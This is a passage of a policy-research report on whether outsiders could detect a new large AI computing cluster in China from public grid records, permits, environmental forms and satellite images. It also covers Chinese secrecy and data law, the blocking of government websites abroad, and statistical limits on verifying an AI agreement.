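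Neither kind of table is likely to show our cluster directly. Its dedicated substation would belong to the user, and the supply company has no reason to offer that capacity to anyone else. The load would still use capacity at the 500-kilovolt station upstream, but State Grid's city companies cover only lower voltages. Market members can see the remaining capacity of key transmission corridors within a province, by year, month and week.

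The *供电企业信息公开实施办法*, which sets supply companies' disclosure duties, requires them to publish some information on their own initiative and release other information on request. Article 6 excludes trade secrets unless the third party agrees to disclosure or withholding them would seriously harm the public interest. A developer's plans have obvious commercial value, so a supply company could withhold a connection application as a trade secret without calling it a state secret.

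Japan is much more open about its network. Its grid companies must publish demand by location, past power flows and plans for new lines and transformers on their websites once a year, according to a table of disclosure duties from OCCTO, the body that coordinates them. They update the network's layout and expected flows every month. Those records overlap with two of the six that China's grid companies keep closed, the substation forecasts and the network model. Japan's grid companies face the same physical threats as China's, so a modern grid can evidently operate with this much disclosure, although the Japanese government may accept more risk.

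### What the companies themselves don't know

Even State Grid's internal files on data centers have gaps. Wang and colleagues point out that China has an unusual advantage, since a few grid companies with unified management could easily apply one registration system to all data centers. However, it has introduced few such systems. The NDRC, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and regional communications offices oversee data-center development, and they often leave grid companies out of the early planning. Officials frequently approve a project before anyone has planned the grid for it, and they seldom send grid companies the energy details promptly or in a standard form.

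Without those details, the grid company has to rely on the developer's declared demand. A developer that expects grid capacity to be scarce has a reason to ask for more than it needs. One that wants a quick connection, or less attention, has a reason to ask for less and apply for an increase later. The connection application is therefore good evidence of what a company requested, but establishing what it built still requires meter data.

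Wang Zesen of State Grid Jibei told Yicai Global that grid operators can monitor the meters and substations but can't see the computing work inside a data center. He said that how grid companies, investors and regulators should share that information remains unresolved. The file also wouldn't identify the chips unless the developer had volunteered those details.

Grid companies are learning more about data centers as they ask them to help balance the grid. During an evening peak in August 2026, 11 computing centers in State Grid Jibei's area freed more than 100 megawatts within about ten minutes, an engineer told Yicai Global. *Shanghai's computing-grid coordination marks a national first* (Li, 2026) describes a trial in which 16 operators, including Alibaba, China Telecom and GDS, cut Shanghai's peak load by 97.8 megawatts. To run such trials, a grid company has to know which of its users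 are data centers and how far each can reduce its load.

These trials also show why a meter reading is a poor measure of computing. The Shanghai operators met their target partly by switching to diesel generators, which could keep the servers running while the load on the grid fell, and by moving work to other regions, where the computing continued. Li compares the cut to switching off almost 140,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The power conversion is correct, but it isn't evidence that anyone switched off any H100s.

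Wang and colleagues want to fill these gaps when a user applies for a connection. For each data center, the grid company would record:

- the rated IT power, cooling type, backup arrangements, number of racks and floor area;
- whether the data center has its own building or shares one;
- a direct link to the site's readings in the grid company's metering system.

The link to the meter is the main improvement over European practice. The European Union requires data centers of 500 kilowatts or more to report their energy use, but only periodically and without linking the reports to electricity meters. Wang and colleagues warn that some operators may understate their consumption when costs or regulation give them a reason to. With a link to the meter, an official could check a declaration without asking the operator for more data. This record would still omit the chips and the work they do,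 so it would be much better for finding large sites than for deciding which of them an AI agreement covers.

Wang and colleagues suggest using software to recognize unregistered data centers from their pattern of electricity use. A data center draws a lot of power for its size, day and night, while power use in an office or shopping mall follows opening hours. Studies they cite report accuracy above 85 to 90 percent in telling data centers from other buildings. A grid company could use the method to look for a computing cluster that official statistics would miss because its developer had registered it as a factory.

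Software that is 90 percent accurate would still produce many false alarms. Suppose a province has 2,000 large users, of which 20 are data centers, and the software misclassifies one in ten of each kind. It would find 18 of the data centers but also flag 198 other users, so only one flagged user in 12 would be a data center. Restricting the search to loads above 100 megawatts would leave far fewer sites to visit. Some of those would be aluminum smelters, which also run day and night, but inspectors could easily tell them from data centers on a visit.

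### Why a record may be missing

An outsider may fail to find a site's record for several reasons that are at least as common as government concealment, and each calls for a different next step.

| Reason | Example | How an outsider might recognize it |
|---|---|---|
| Secret by law | The approval file of a classified project | Rarely possible; a secret-project code on a tender would be a sign |
| Commercially confidential | A user's connection application | The rules restrict this type of record for every user |
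| Never compiled | A national register that links data centers to their meters | Chinese experts are still asking for one |
| Posted and removed | An environmental form after its comment period | A dead link, or a copy in a web archive |
| Blocked abroad | A notice on a provincial government's website | It opens in Shanghai but not in Amsterdam |

Records may disappear for innocent reasons, such as an environment bureau taking down a form after the comment period ends, but some are removed for political reasons. Article 34 of the State Secrets Law requires website operators to delete information involving state secrets when the authorities tell them to. After a 2022 United Nations report on Xinjiang drew on Chinese government websites, the authorities removed several of the sources and later reposted them without the sensitive passages, according to *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*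 (Brussee, 2026). The only practical way to find such a change is to compare an archived copy with the current page.

### Secrecy, data and mapping law

The revised State Secrets Law took effect on May 1, 2024. Article 13 covers information whose leak could harm China's security or interests, including secrets in economic and social development and in science and technology. Those categories are broad enough to include some information about the power system. Article 14 sets three levels of secrecy, which under Article 20 normally last up to 10, 20 or 30 years.

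An outsider can't easily find out which grid records are secret. Under Article 15, the national secrecy administration and the relevant ministries decide what counts as secret in each field, but they only have to announce those decisions "within the relevant scope", meaning to the people concerned. City-level agencies can also classify information at the two lower levels of secrecy, so two cities might treat similar records differently.

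Records that are already public have some protection. Article 4 requires officials to publish whatever laws and regulations say should be public, and the State Council's (2024) implementing regulations bar them from classifying it. This should help keep environmental report forms available, because bureaus must legally post them. It doesn't help with connection applications or substation forecasts, which nobody has a duty to publish.

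Two newer provisions matter more for this kind of research. Article 36 requires agencies to guard against leaks that result from combining data, and to protect data that becomes a state secret once combined. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* describes this as a new duty for the organizations that handle such data. An official could decide that a map of every large data center's power supply is harmful, even if every entry came from a public form and a single entry, such as one substation's transformer size, may be harmless. Article 35 requires agencies to review information before they publish it, which gives the official a chance to act on that concern.

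Article 64 creates a weaker category, work secrets, for information that isn't a state secret but could have "certain adverse effects" if it leaked. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that the category applies mainly to government staff and isn't aimed at foreign companies, but concedes that it makes the boundary less clear. Even if that reading is right, the category could affect outsiders indirectly, because an official who is unsure about releasing a list of energy-review decisions can treat it as a work secret without having to show that its release would endanger the country.

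Data law adds a separate grading system. The Data Security Law of 2021 applies to information in any form, and the Network Data Security Management Regulations require officials to grade network data by its importance and by the harm that a leak, theft or alteration would cause. "Important data" is one of the higher grades. A company generally needs a government security assessment before sending such data abroad, so a Chinese firm can legally hold a record and still be barred from sharing it with a foreign partner.

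The NEA has now applied this system to energy. Its trial measures cover data from activities that include energy planning and production, according to SESEC's *China Releases Trial Measures on Data Security Management in the Energy Sector*. They took effect on July 1, 2026, according to GMT8 Press. Trivium China's *State releases new data classifications for energy industry* (2026) reports that the NEA released a guide to classifying and grading energy data one day earlier. A network model is an obvious candidate for a high grade because an attacker could use it to choose targets. One data center's monthly consumption seems much less dangerous, though officials might think differently if the user were a military supplier.

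Mapping rules bar public maps from showing the attributes of important power and communications facilities, which presumably include a substation's voltage and capacity. The maps also can't show exact coordinates unless the state has formally published them. These rules may help explain why some developers in Datong left coordinates out of their environmental forms, although others nearby included them. A form isn't a public map, but an outsider who plotted substations from many forms would be making the kind of map the rules are meant to prevent.

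### Websites that don't open abroad

Some records are public in China but inaccessible to foreign readers. In November 2025, Brussee tested all 13,508 websites in the official database of Chinese government sites, using home internet connections in 14 places, including Shanghai. He gave each site three 15-second attempts from each place.

| Test location | Sites that opened |
|---|---|
| Shanghai | 91.3% |
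| Hong Kong | 66.4% |
| Taiwan | 64.9% |
| South Africa | 49.7% |
| Netherlands | 46.7% |

A reader in the Netherlands could not open almost half of the sites that worked in Shanghai, assuming that the sites that opened in the Netherlands also worked in Shanghai. Most of the loss was probably unintentional. Between 38 and 40 percent of requests from outside mainland China timed out, which Brussee attributes largely to slow and fragmented connections into the country. He found clear signs of deliberate blocking on roughly 10 percent of sites, where either the server refused foreign visitors or the system that translates web addresses into server locations failed for anyone outside China.

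Blocking tends to cover many websites in the same province. Since October 2022, Anhui has consistently blocked foreign visitors from at least 51 provincial websites and from those of most of its local governments. Wuhu, one of the East Data West Computing program's ten clusters, is in Anhui. Some departments in Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang and Beijing use the address-based method.

This pattern matters because an outsider usually needs several offices' records to identify one site, and the chances of opening those offices' websites are not independent. If they were, and each website had a 51 percent chance of opening, the four holding the filing, energy review, land record and environmental form would all open only 7 percent of the time. Because they are not, an outsider is more likely to find most of one province's records available and most of another's missing, and could then mistake a difference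 in web access for a difference in construction.

Company databases are also harder to use from abroad. Brussee reports that foreign users lost access to several platforms in 2022 and 2023, including Qichacha, which compiles company records. Another database, Aiqicha, displays a notice that laws and regulations prevent it from serving users outside mainland China. Some platforms require a Chinese phone number, which is linked to its owner's identity card, and others have canceled foreign customers' licenses. Without such a database, it is much harder to use the registration number in the Guangling form to find out who owns the company.

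Brussee found no published national policy that would settle whether Beijing ordered the blocking, and he calls his evidence on motives circumstantial. Local officials manage their own websites, and a leak of state secrets or a security breach means automatic failure in their annual inspection. The inspectors also check how fast pages load, but they don't have to test from abroad. Blocking foreign visitors therefore poses little risk to an official's career, while a leak could damage it.

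### The case for secrecy and the case for openness

There are serious arguments for tighter control. In China Daily's *New regulations to help protect State secrets* (2024), officials from the Ministry of Justice and the national secrecy administration warn that leaks and thefts are becoming more varied and harder to detect as secrets move onto computer networks. A detailed model of the grid could help an enemy work out which few substations to attack to black out a city. Government websites also face attacks that flood them with traffic, much of it from abroad, and blocking foreign addresses reduces that traffic. Brussee notes that the United States also blocks users in mainland China and Hong Kong from a range of its government and military sites.

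In 2018, China's secrecy administration posted an article arguing that large-scale data analysis blurs the line between secret and public information. Officials' worry about combining data also has a basis, because an outsider can make a fair estimate of a data center's load from public documents that each reveal little.

Researchers who want more disclosure are usually thinking of the electricity market, not arms control. Wang Xuan and Chen Jingying of the Regulatory Assistance Project, an energy policy group, commented on the draft market rules in December 2023. They argued that open data helps regulators detect companies with too much market power, check emissions and connect renewable energy, and they asked for uniform data formats so that platforms could share information. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that the government should publish data centers' energy use and emissions, as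 it could for steel or cement.

MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, adds that falling government transparency affects Chinese citizens as much as foreigners. A Guangling resident who wants to know whether a data center will strain the local grid loses access to the same records as a foreign inspector.

The security argument is much stronger for some of the six records than for others. An attacker could do real damage with a full network model or live meter readings from a military site. The reason for hiding the total capacity that data centers have requested in each province is less clear, since the NDRC could publish it without naming a user or a substation. The case for hiding a large user's city, voltage and capacity is also weak, because the market rules already let every generator and retailer in the same market see them. A determined foreign intelligence service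 can probably get that list from someone at one of those companies, but a researcher who uses only open documents can't.

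## Testing whether an outsider could spot a new cluster

An outsider's chances of spotting our 300-megawatt cluster depend mostly on who builds it and where. The table compares four versions of the site, using only open documents and no satellite images. In each version, construction takes 18 months and the owner files the project two months before work begins, so the first record could appear 20 months before the servers start.

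| Site | Records likely to appear | Earliest date | What they would establish | Signals missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial, in a hub | News of the contract; investment filing; environmental report form for the substation; sometimes a company disclosure | 20 months before the start | Exact place; upper limit on size; owner; purpose only if the company advertises it | Tenant, chips, actual load |
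| Commercial, outside the hubs | Investment filing; environmental report form; perhaps a wind or solar approval | 20 months for someone already watching the county, otherwise about 5 | Exact place; upper limit on size; a project company as owner; purpose seldom | Tenant, chips, actual load, hub plans and statistics |
| Inside an industrial or privately supplied complex | Filing by the complex's owner; power-plant approvals; a substation form only if the complex needs a new substation | 20 months for the filing, 18 or less for a power plant | The complex, but perhaps not the building; at best the size of the whole complex; its owner; purpose seldom | A dedicated substation, a separate consumption figure, tenant, chips |
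| State site exempt from publication | Perhaps none; possibly a new public substation nearby | None that an outsider can count on | Nothing about the site itself | All of the project's own records |

The hub site is the easiest to spot because companies and local governments both want publicity for projects there. VNET announced a signing ceremony with Ulanqab's government in March 2024, the month land clearing began, and the first building was running by July 2025, according to *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the computing used for AI. An outsider who read the announcement had about 15 months' notice. The tenant is much less certain. Epoch AI lists ByteDance as the chips' owner and user but marks both entries as speculative.

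A commercial site outside the hubs has to file nearly the same papers, but fewer people are looking for them. The Guangling form gave an exact location and enough detail to calculate a firm load of 285 megawatts, but no published plan would have led an outsider to that county. China has about 330 prefecture-level areas, most with their own environment bureau. Catching every form during its short comment period would take a weekly check of each bureau, or some 17,000 checks a year. Software could do this easily from Shanghai, but about half of the government websites wouldn't open from the Netherlands.

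The new data halls in an industrial complex might run on an existing substation. The owner would still have to file the project and pass an energy-conservation review, but no substation form would show the site's size. If the complex already drew 900 megawatts, an outsider could infer little about one new user from its total consumption.

Private power supply alone doesn't make a site hard to find. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reports that Envision Group, a Chinese green-technology company, opened an AI campus in Ulanqab on August 6, 2026, and told reporters the campus would have 2 gigawatts of capacity with its own renewable supply. A complex would be much harder to find if its owner didn't want customers or publicity for its data center.

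An outsider using only documents would very probably miss the exempt state site. A grid plan might mention a new 500-kilovolt station in the area, but it wouldn't name the user. Satellite images would still show the buildings and their cooling equipment, which could help someone who knew where to look.

### Confirming a known site at Horinger

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives an unusually detailed outside estimate of a Chinese AI site, Huawei's campus in the Horinger New Area. It estimates that the campus has 170 megawatts of IT power and that its chips can do as many calculations per second as about 81,000 Nvidia H100s. At a PUE of 1.2, the campus would draw up to 204 megawatts in total, well above the threshold for a large computing load.

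Cottier and Bye (2026) explain in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* how Epoch AI reached these figures. Nearly all the electricity servers use turns into heat, so the size of a building's cooling equipment limits how much power its servers can draw. The researchers bought high-resolution satellite images and measured the cooling units on the roofs. They left out the campus's north zone, where the buildings have too few cooling towers for dense AI servers. The four finished buildings in the other two zones have enough cooling for about 286 megawatts of IT power.

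Next they looked for signs that the buildings were running. In one image, water vapor seemed to be rising from a cooling tower. In another, several fans had colored "ghosts", which appear when the blades move while the satellite is recording. They concluded that three of the four buildings were in use.

The 170-megawatt figure also depends on a Chinese statistic. Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by the share of racks reportedly in use across the Horinger New Area, about 76 percent:

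- 286 MW × 76% = 217 MW for all four buildings
- 217 MW − 46 MW for the building not yet running = 171 MW

The small difference from 170 is due to rounding. But the occupancy rate covers the whole district, and Huawei may fill its own halls faster than other companies. The three working buildings would have about 224 megawatts of IT power if they were full.

To estimate computing capacity from power, Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's chip sales and assumed chips go into service four months after sale. They estimate the campus is running about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips. Their 90 percent confidence interval spans a factor of about four, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

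Chinese documents helped more with the campus's dates and purpose than with its size. Huawei's material indicates that the campus has "hypernode" servers, which the company designs mainly for training and running large models. Work began with an official ceremony in October 2023. In September 2026 a local government announced that Building 2's "completion acceptance filing" was done, so Epoch AI expects the building to be running by late December.

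Epoch AI says it based its power and computing timeline on images, its cooling model, company disclosures and chip data. It doesn't list permits or grid records, so the Horinger case doesn't test how well an outsider could spot a new cluster from power records alone.

A substation filing could provide a second estimate. At a PUE of 1.2, 286 megawatts of IT power would need 343 megawatts in total, or about 361 MVA of firm capacity, plus whatever the north zone uses. If the campus had only the three 100-MVA transformers that Huawei planned to install first at each of its Gui'an sites, the cooling estimate would be much too high. Filings are especially useful in China because, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* points out, substations there are often inside buildings, where satellites can't see the transformers.

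Where Epoch AI could check its cooling model, the predictions were 77 to 118 percent of the reference values. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. For our cluster's 240 megawatts of IT power, that range is about 171 to 336 megawatts. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

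Even an exact power figure wouldn't show how much computing a site can do. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* lists Alibaba's site at 169 megawatts of IT power, almost the same as Horinger, but only 32,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI thinks Alibaba uses Nvidia's weaker H20 chips. If an agreement limited computing instead of power, an inspector who relied on power records could treat the two sites as equal, even though Horinger has two and a half times the computing capacity.

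### Permits and announcements need checking

Documents can also be wrong about what exists at a site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares official timelines, permits and company announcements with images of two sites, neither in China.

The first is a planned 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its developer, Khazna, announced on April 21, 2025, that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 shows that workers hadn't finished laying the foundations. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". It had also promised in October 2024 that the data center would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but six months later it moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

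The second is Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, where permits covered 15 temporary gas turbines. Aerial photographs showed 35 in April 2025. Anyone who estimated the site's own generating capacity from the permits would have missed more than half of it.

This is strong evidence that an outsider should check a filing against images before relying on it. It doesn't show how often Chinese filings are wrong, but Chinese developers have similar reasons to announce early, and their forms can describe equipment they install years later or never. For Huawei's Gui'an sites, recent images might show how many of the eight transformer bays are occupied, if the design leaves them visible from above.

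### Finding a site without an address

The Horinger campus was easy to locate because Huawei and the local government had both publicized it and it is in a designated data-center zone. Epoch AI usually starts from company announcements, news, existing databases or social media posts, and sometimes notices one site while studying another. It acknowledges that this method will miss obscure data centers and that some local governments publish far fewer permits than others.

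Cottier and Bye searched China's major hubs broadly and studied several of the largest candidates in depth. They concluded that only VNET's Ulanqab campus and Huawei's site in Wuhu were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Their search is useful evidence about well-known sites in the hubs, but much weaker evidence about places like Guangling, which is outside the hubs and whose expansion alone will have room for about 228 megawatts of IT power.

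Envision's campus doesn't fit easily with this conclusion either. Global Times calls it the world's largest single AI computing facility, but Cottier and Bye don't name it among the sites that match Horinger. Most of its planned 2 gigawatts may not be in use yet, or Cottier and Bye may not have reviewed the campus in depth.

Documents have led outsiders to sites that weren't already well known. Bloomberg's search of approvals and tenders found 39 planned data centers in two western regions, and the environmental forms from Datong identified individual projects in rural counties. The largest outside count comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that the firm tracks more than 1,000 facilities in China, run by over 60 operators, with a total capacity above 24 gigawatts. Few outsiders can check the entries because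 SemiAnalysis sells its building-level data. Still, a count of this size suggests that someone with enough money and Chinese-speaking staff can find most ordinary commercial sites.

Even a widely reported site may have no published location. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* reports that the AI company Z.ai has begun using a site more than three times the size of our cluster, but its source didn't disclose the location. The site may not be full. Horinger uses about 1.5 kilowatts of IT power per chip. At that rate, a 1-gigawatt site would need between 530,000 and 670,000 chips, depending on whether the gigawatt includes cooling. That is most of the roughly 812,000 AI chips that Tom's Hardware reports Huawei shipped in the previous year.

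Satellite images are a poor way to search a whole country for data centers. The Federation of American Scientists warns that it may not be feasible to identify large ones without already knowing their locations, because they can look too much like other industrial buildings. Commercial images start at roughly $15 per square kilometer, so covering China's 9.6 million square kilometers once would cost at least $144 million. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of about ten meters, which is enough to show cleared land but too coarse to count cooling fans.

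Public documents can make it affordable to search for a new cluster with satellite images. Ulanqab covers about 54,500 square kilometers, so imaging all of it once would cost about $0.8 million at the lowest price. If an environmental form gives the site's coordinates, an outsider needs only one image, which costs between a few hundred and several thousand dollars. Combining documents and images would therefore work much better than using either alone, except at sites with no public documents.

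### Coverage and China's share

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that its database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on September 16, 2026. By December 3 the estimate was 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. The interval is so wide that even Epoch AI can't say with confidence whether its database covers a third of the world's capacity or three quarters.

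The coverage estimate has also changed for reasons other than new discoveries. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that in July Epoch AI tracked more than 60 sites with the equivalent of about 12 million H100s, or 27 percent of the world total. Globaia (2026), which republishes the data, shows about 13.9 million for September 1. Tracked capacity grew by only 16 percent, while the coverage estimate rose from 27 to 44 percent. The July figures imply a world total of about 44 million H100-equivalents, and the September figures about 32 million. Unless the definitions changed, most of the apparent improvement in coverage came from a lower estimate of the world total.

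China accounts for a small part of the database. Liang counts three Chinese sites among the more than 60 in July. The entries for Horinger, Ulanqab and Zhangbei add up as follows:

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| VNET, Ulanqab | 221 MW | 123,000 |
| Alibaba, Zhangbei | 169 MW | 32,000 |
| Total | 560 MW | 236,000 |

By late November the database had grown to 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, according to Epoch AI. The three sites make up 3.6 percent of that power, and 1.7 percent of the computing capacity tracked on September 1. Adding Huawei's Wuhu site would raise the share of power to about 5 percent if it is similar in size to Horinger or VNET's campus.

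These percentages are shares of the sites Epoch AI has found, so they don't measure China's share of world computing. Part of the gap is certainly real, since export controls limit the chips Chinese companies can buy, and Cottier and Bye put Horinger at only 7 percent of the computing capacity of the largest US site. But Epoch AI may also have found a smaller fraction of China's sites than of America's.

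Chip sales offer a rough check for other large clusters. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Horinger has about 105,000 of them, and VNET's campus would need about 162,000 to reach its estimated capacity. That leaves about 640,000 chips that are in Wuhu, at other sites, or not yet installed. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the rate at Horinger, they would use about 960 megawatts, the same as four clusters the size of ours. Many are probably spread over smaller data centers, but the sales figures can't rule out another large cluster.

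### Why successes say little about misses

Suppose outsiders have found and confirmed 50 large sites. Their list would look the same whether the country had 55 sites or 500. To estimate how many sites a search misses, a researcher needs either a separate count of the total, as Epoch AI tries to get from chip sales, or a second, independent search.

Biologists use the second method to count animals. If one search of documents finds 40 sites, a separate search of images finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is:

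- 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60 sites

The two searches found 50 different sites between them, so they probably missed about 10. This estimate is reliable only if a site missing from one list is no less likely to be on the other. In China that is often false, because analysts choose where to buy images after reading the documents. If the country also had ten exempt state sites that neither search could reach, the estimated total would still be 60, but the true total would be 70.

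The sites outsiders have confirmed are also unusual. They belong to Huawei, VNET and Alibaba, large companies that advertise cloud services, and they are in designated zones. Even if outsiders could find nearly all such sites, that would not show how likely they are to find an unadvertised cluster in a factory complex.

### Showing that no other site exists

An inspector checking an AI agreement might have to show that a country has no undeclared cluster at all. Suppose she starts out thinking that there is a 50 percent chance of one, and a thorough search finds nothing. How much the search should reassure her depends on how likely it was to find a cluster that existed:

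| Chance that the search would find an existing cluster | Remaining chance of a hidden cluster |
|---|---|
| 30% | 41% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 95% | 5% |

Nobody knows which row applies to China. An exempt state project is the site most worth hiding, and the chance of spotting one is probably closest to the figure in the first row, or even lower. In that case, an empty search result would be only weak evidence that no such site exists.

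Estimates of the total electricity used by China's data centers are too imprecise to reveal one new cluster. They would have to be accurate to about 1 percent, and estimates of the data centers' capacity differ by far more than that. Everlyn and colleagues count just over 24 gigawatts of capacity in China, while Selvaraju and colleagues estimate 32 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Definitions may explain the difference, which equals about 27 clusters of 300 megawatts. Everlyn and colleagues also note that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15.

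Showing that there is no other site therefore requires a list of every user above a given size, including classified ones, with meter readings and a way for the inspector to check that the list is complete. The grid companies could compile most of this list, but they would need information from sites that generate all their own power, and the government would have to agree to release the list.

### The strongest arguments on each side

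The posting requirements on local bodies give some reason for optimism. A commercial cluster leaves records with the investment platform, the land bureau, the environment bureau and often a tender site, and an outsider needs only one good lead. If five records each had an independent 30 percent chance of being readable, the chance that at least one was readable would be 83 percent.

Local officials also have their own reasons to publicize projects. For example, the notice about Building 2 at Horinger appeared in September 2026, well after the revised secrecy law took effect, even though it concerned AI computing at a company under US sanctions.

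Pessimists argue that all these records depend on the state's consent. One decision to classify a project would remove the filing, the review and the form together, so the five chances would no longer be independent, and the 83 percent could fall to nearly zero. The evidence from Horinger and Datong also comes from a period when China had no agreed limit on AI to evade. If it signed one and wanted to cheat, officials would have a new reason to restrict the records that outsiders had found useful. The optimists have the better evidence for commercial sites under present conditions, but the pessimists have the better evidence for a site the state has decided to hide, because more local offices can't help if none of them may publish.

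A researcher could test some of this now by taking a random sample of large data centers from a list like SemiAnalysis's and looking for filings that were public before the servers started. If nearly all the sites had one, early warning from documents would be realistic for ordinary commercial projects. The result would be somewhat too favorable, since outsiders already know about every site on the list. Z.ai's site would be a harder test if its location becomes public, because an outsider could then check whether the local government had posted forms for it all along.

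A blind test would be better, with outsiders submitting their list of large computing loads in one province and the grid company then giving a neutral body its own list for comparison. Even if outsiders found all 30 sites, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 sites without a miss. China's data centers total 32 gigawatts, enough for at most 320 sites of 100 megawatts, so the test would have to cover almost the whole country. The state would also have to include its exempt sites, or the result would apply only to commercial ones.

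The most useful evidence on the pessimists' claim about behavior under an agreement would be a change over time in what bureaus publish. Starting now, outsiders could save every substation form they can reach and record which ones include coordinates, transformer sizes and the owner's name. If those details later disappeared from data-center forms while bureaus kept posting them for factories and railways, the pessimists would probably be right.
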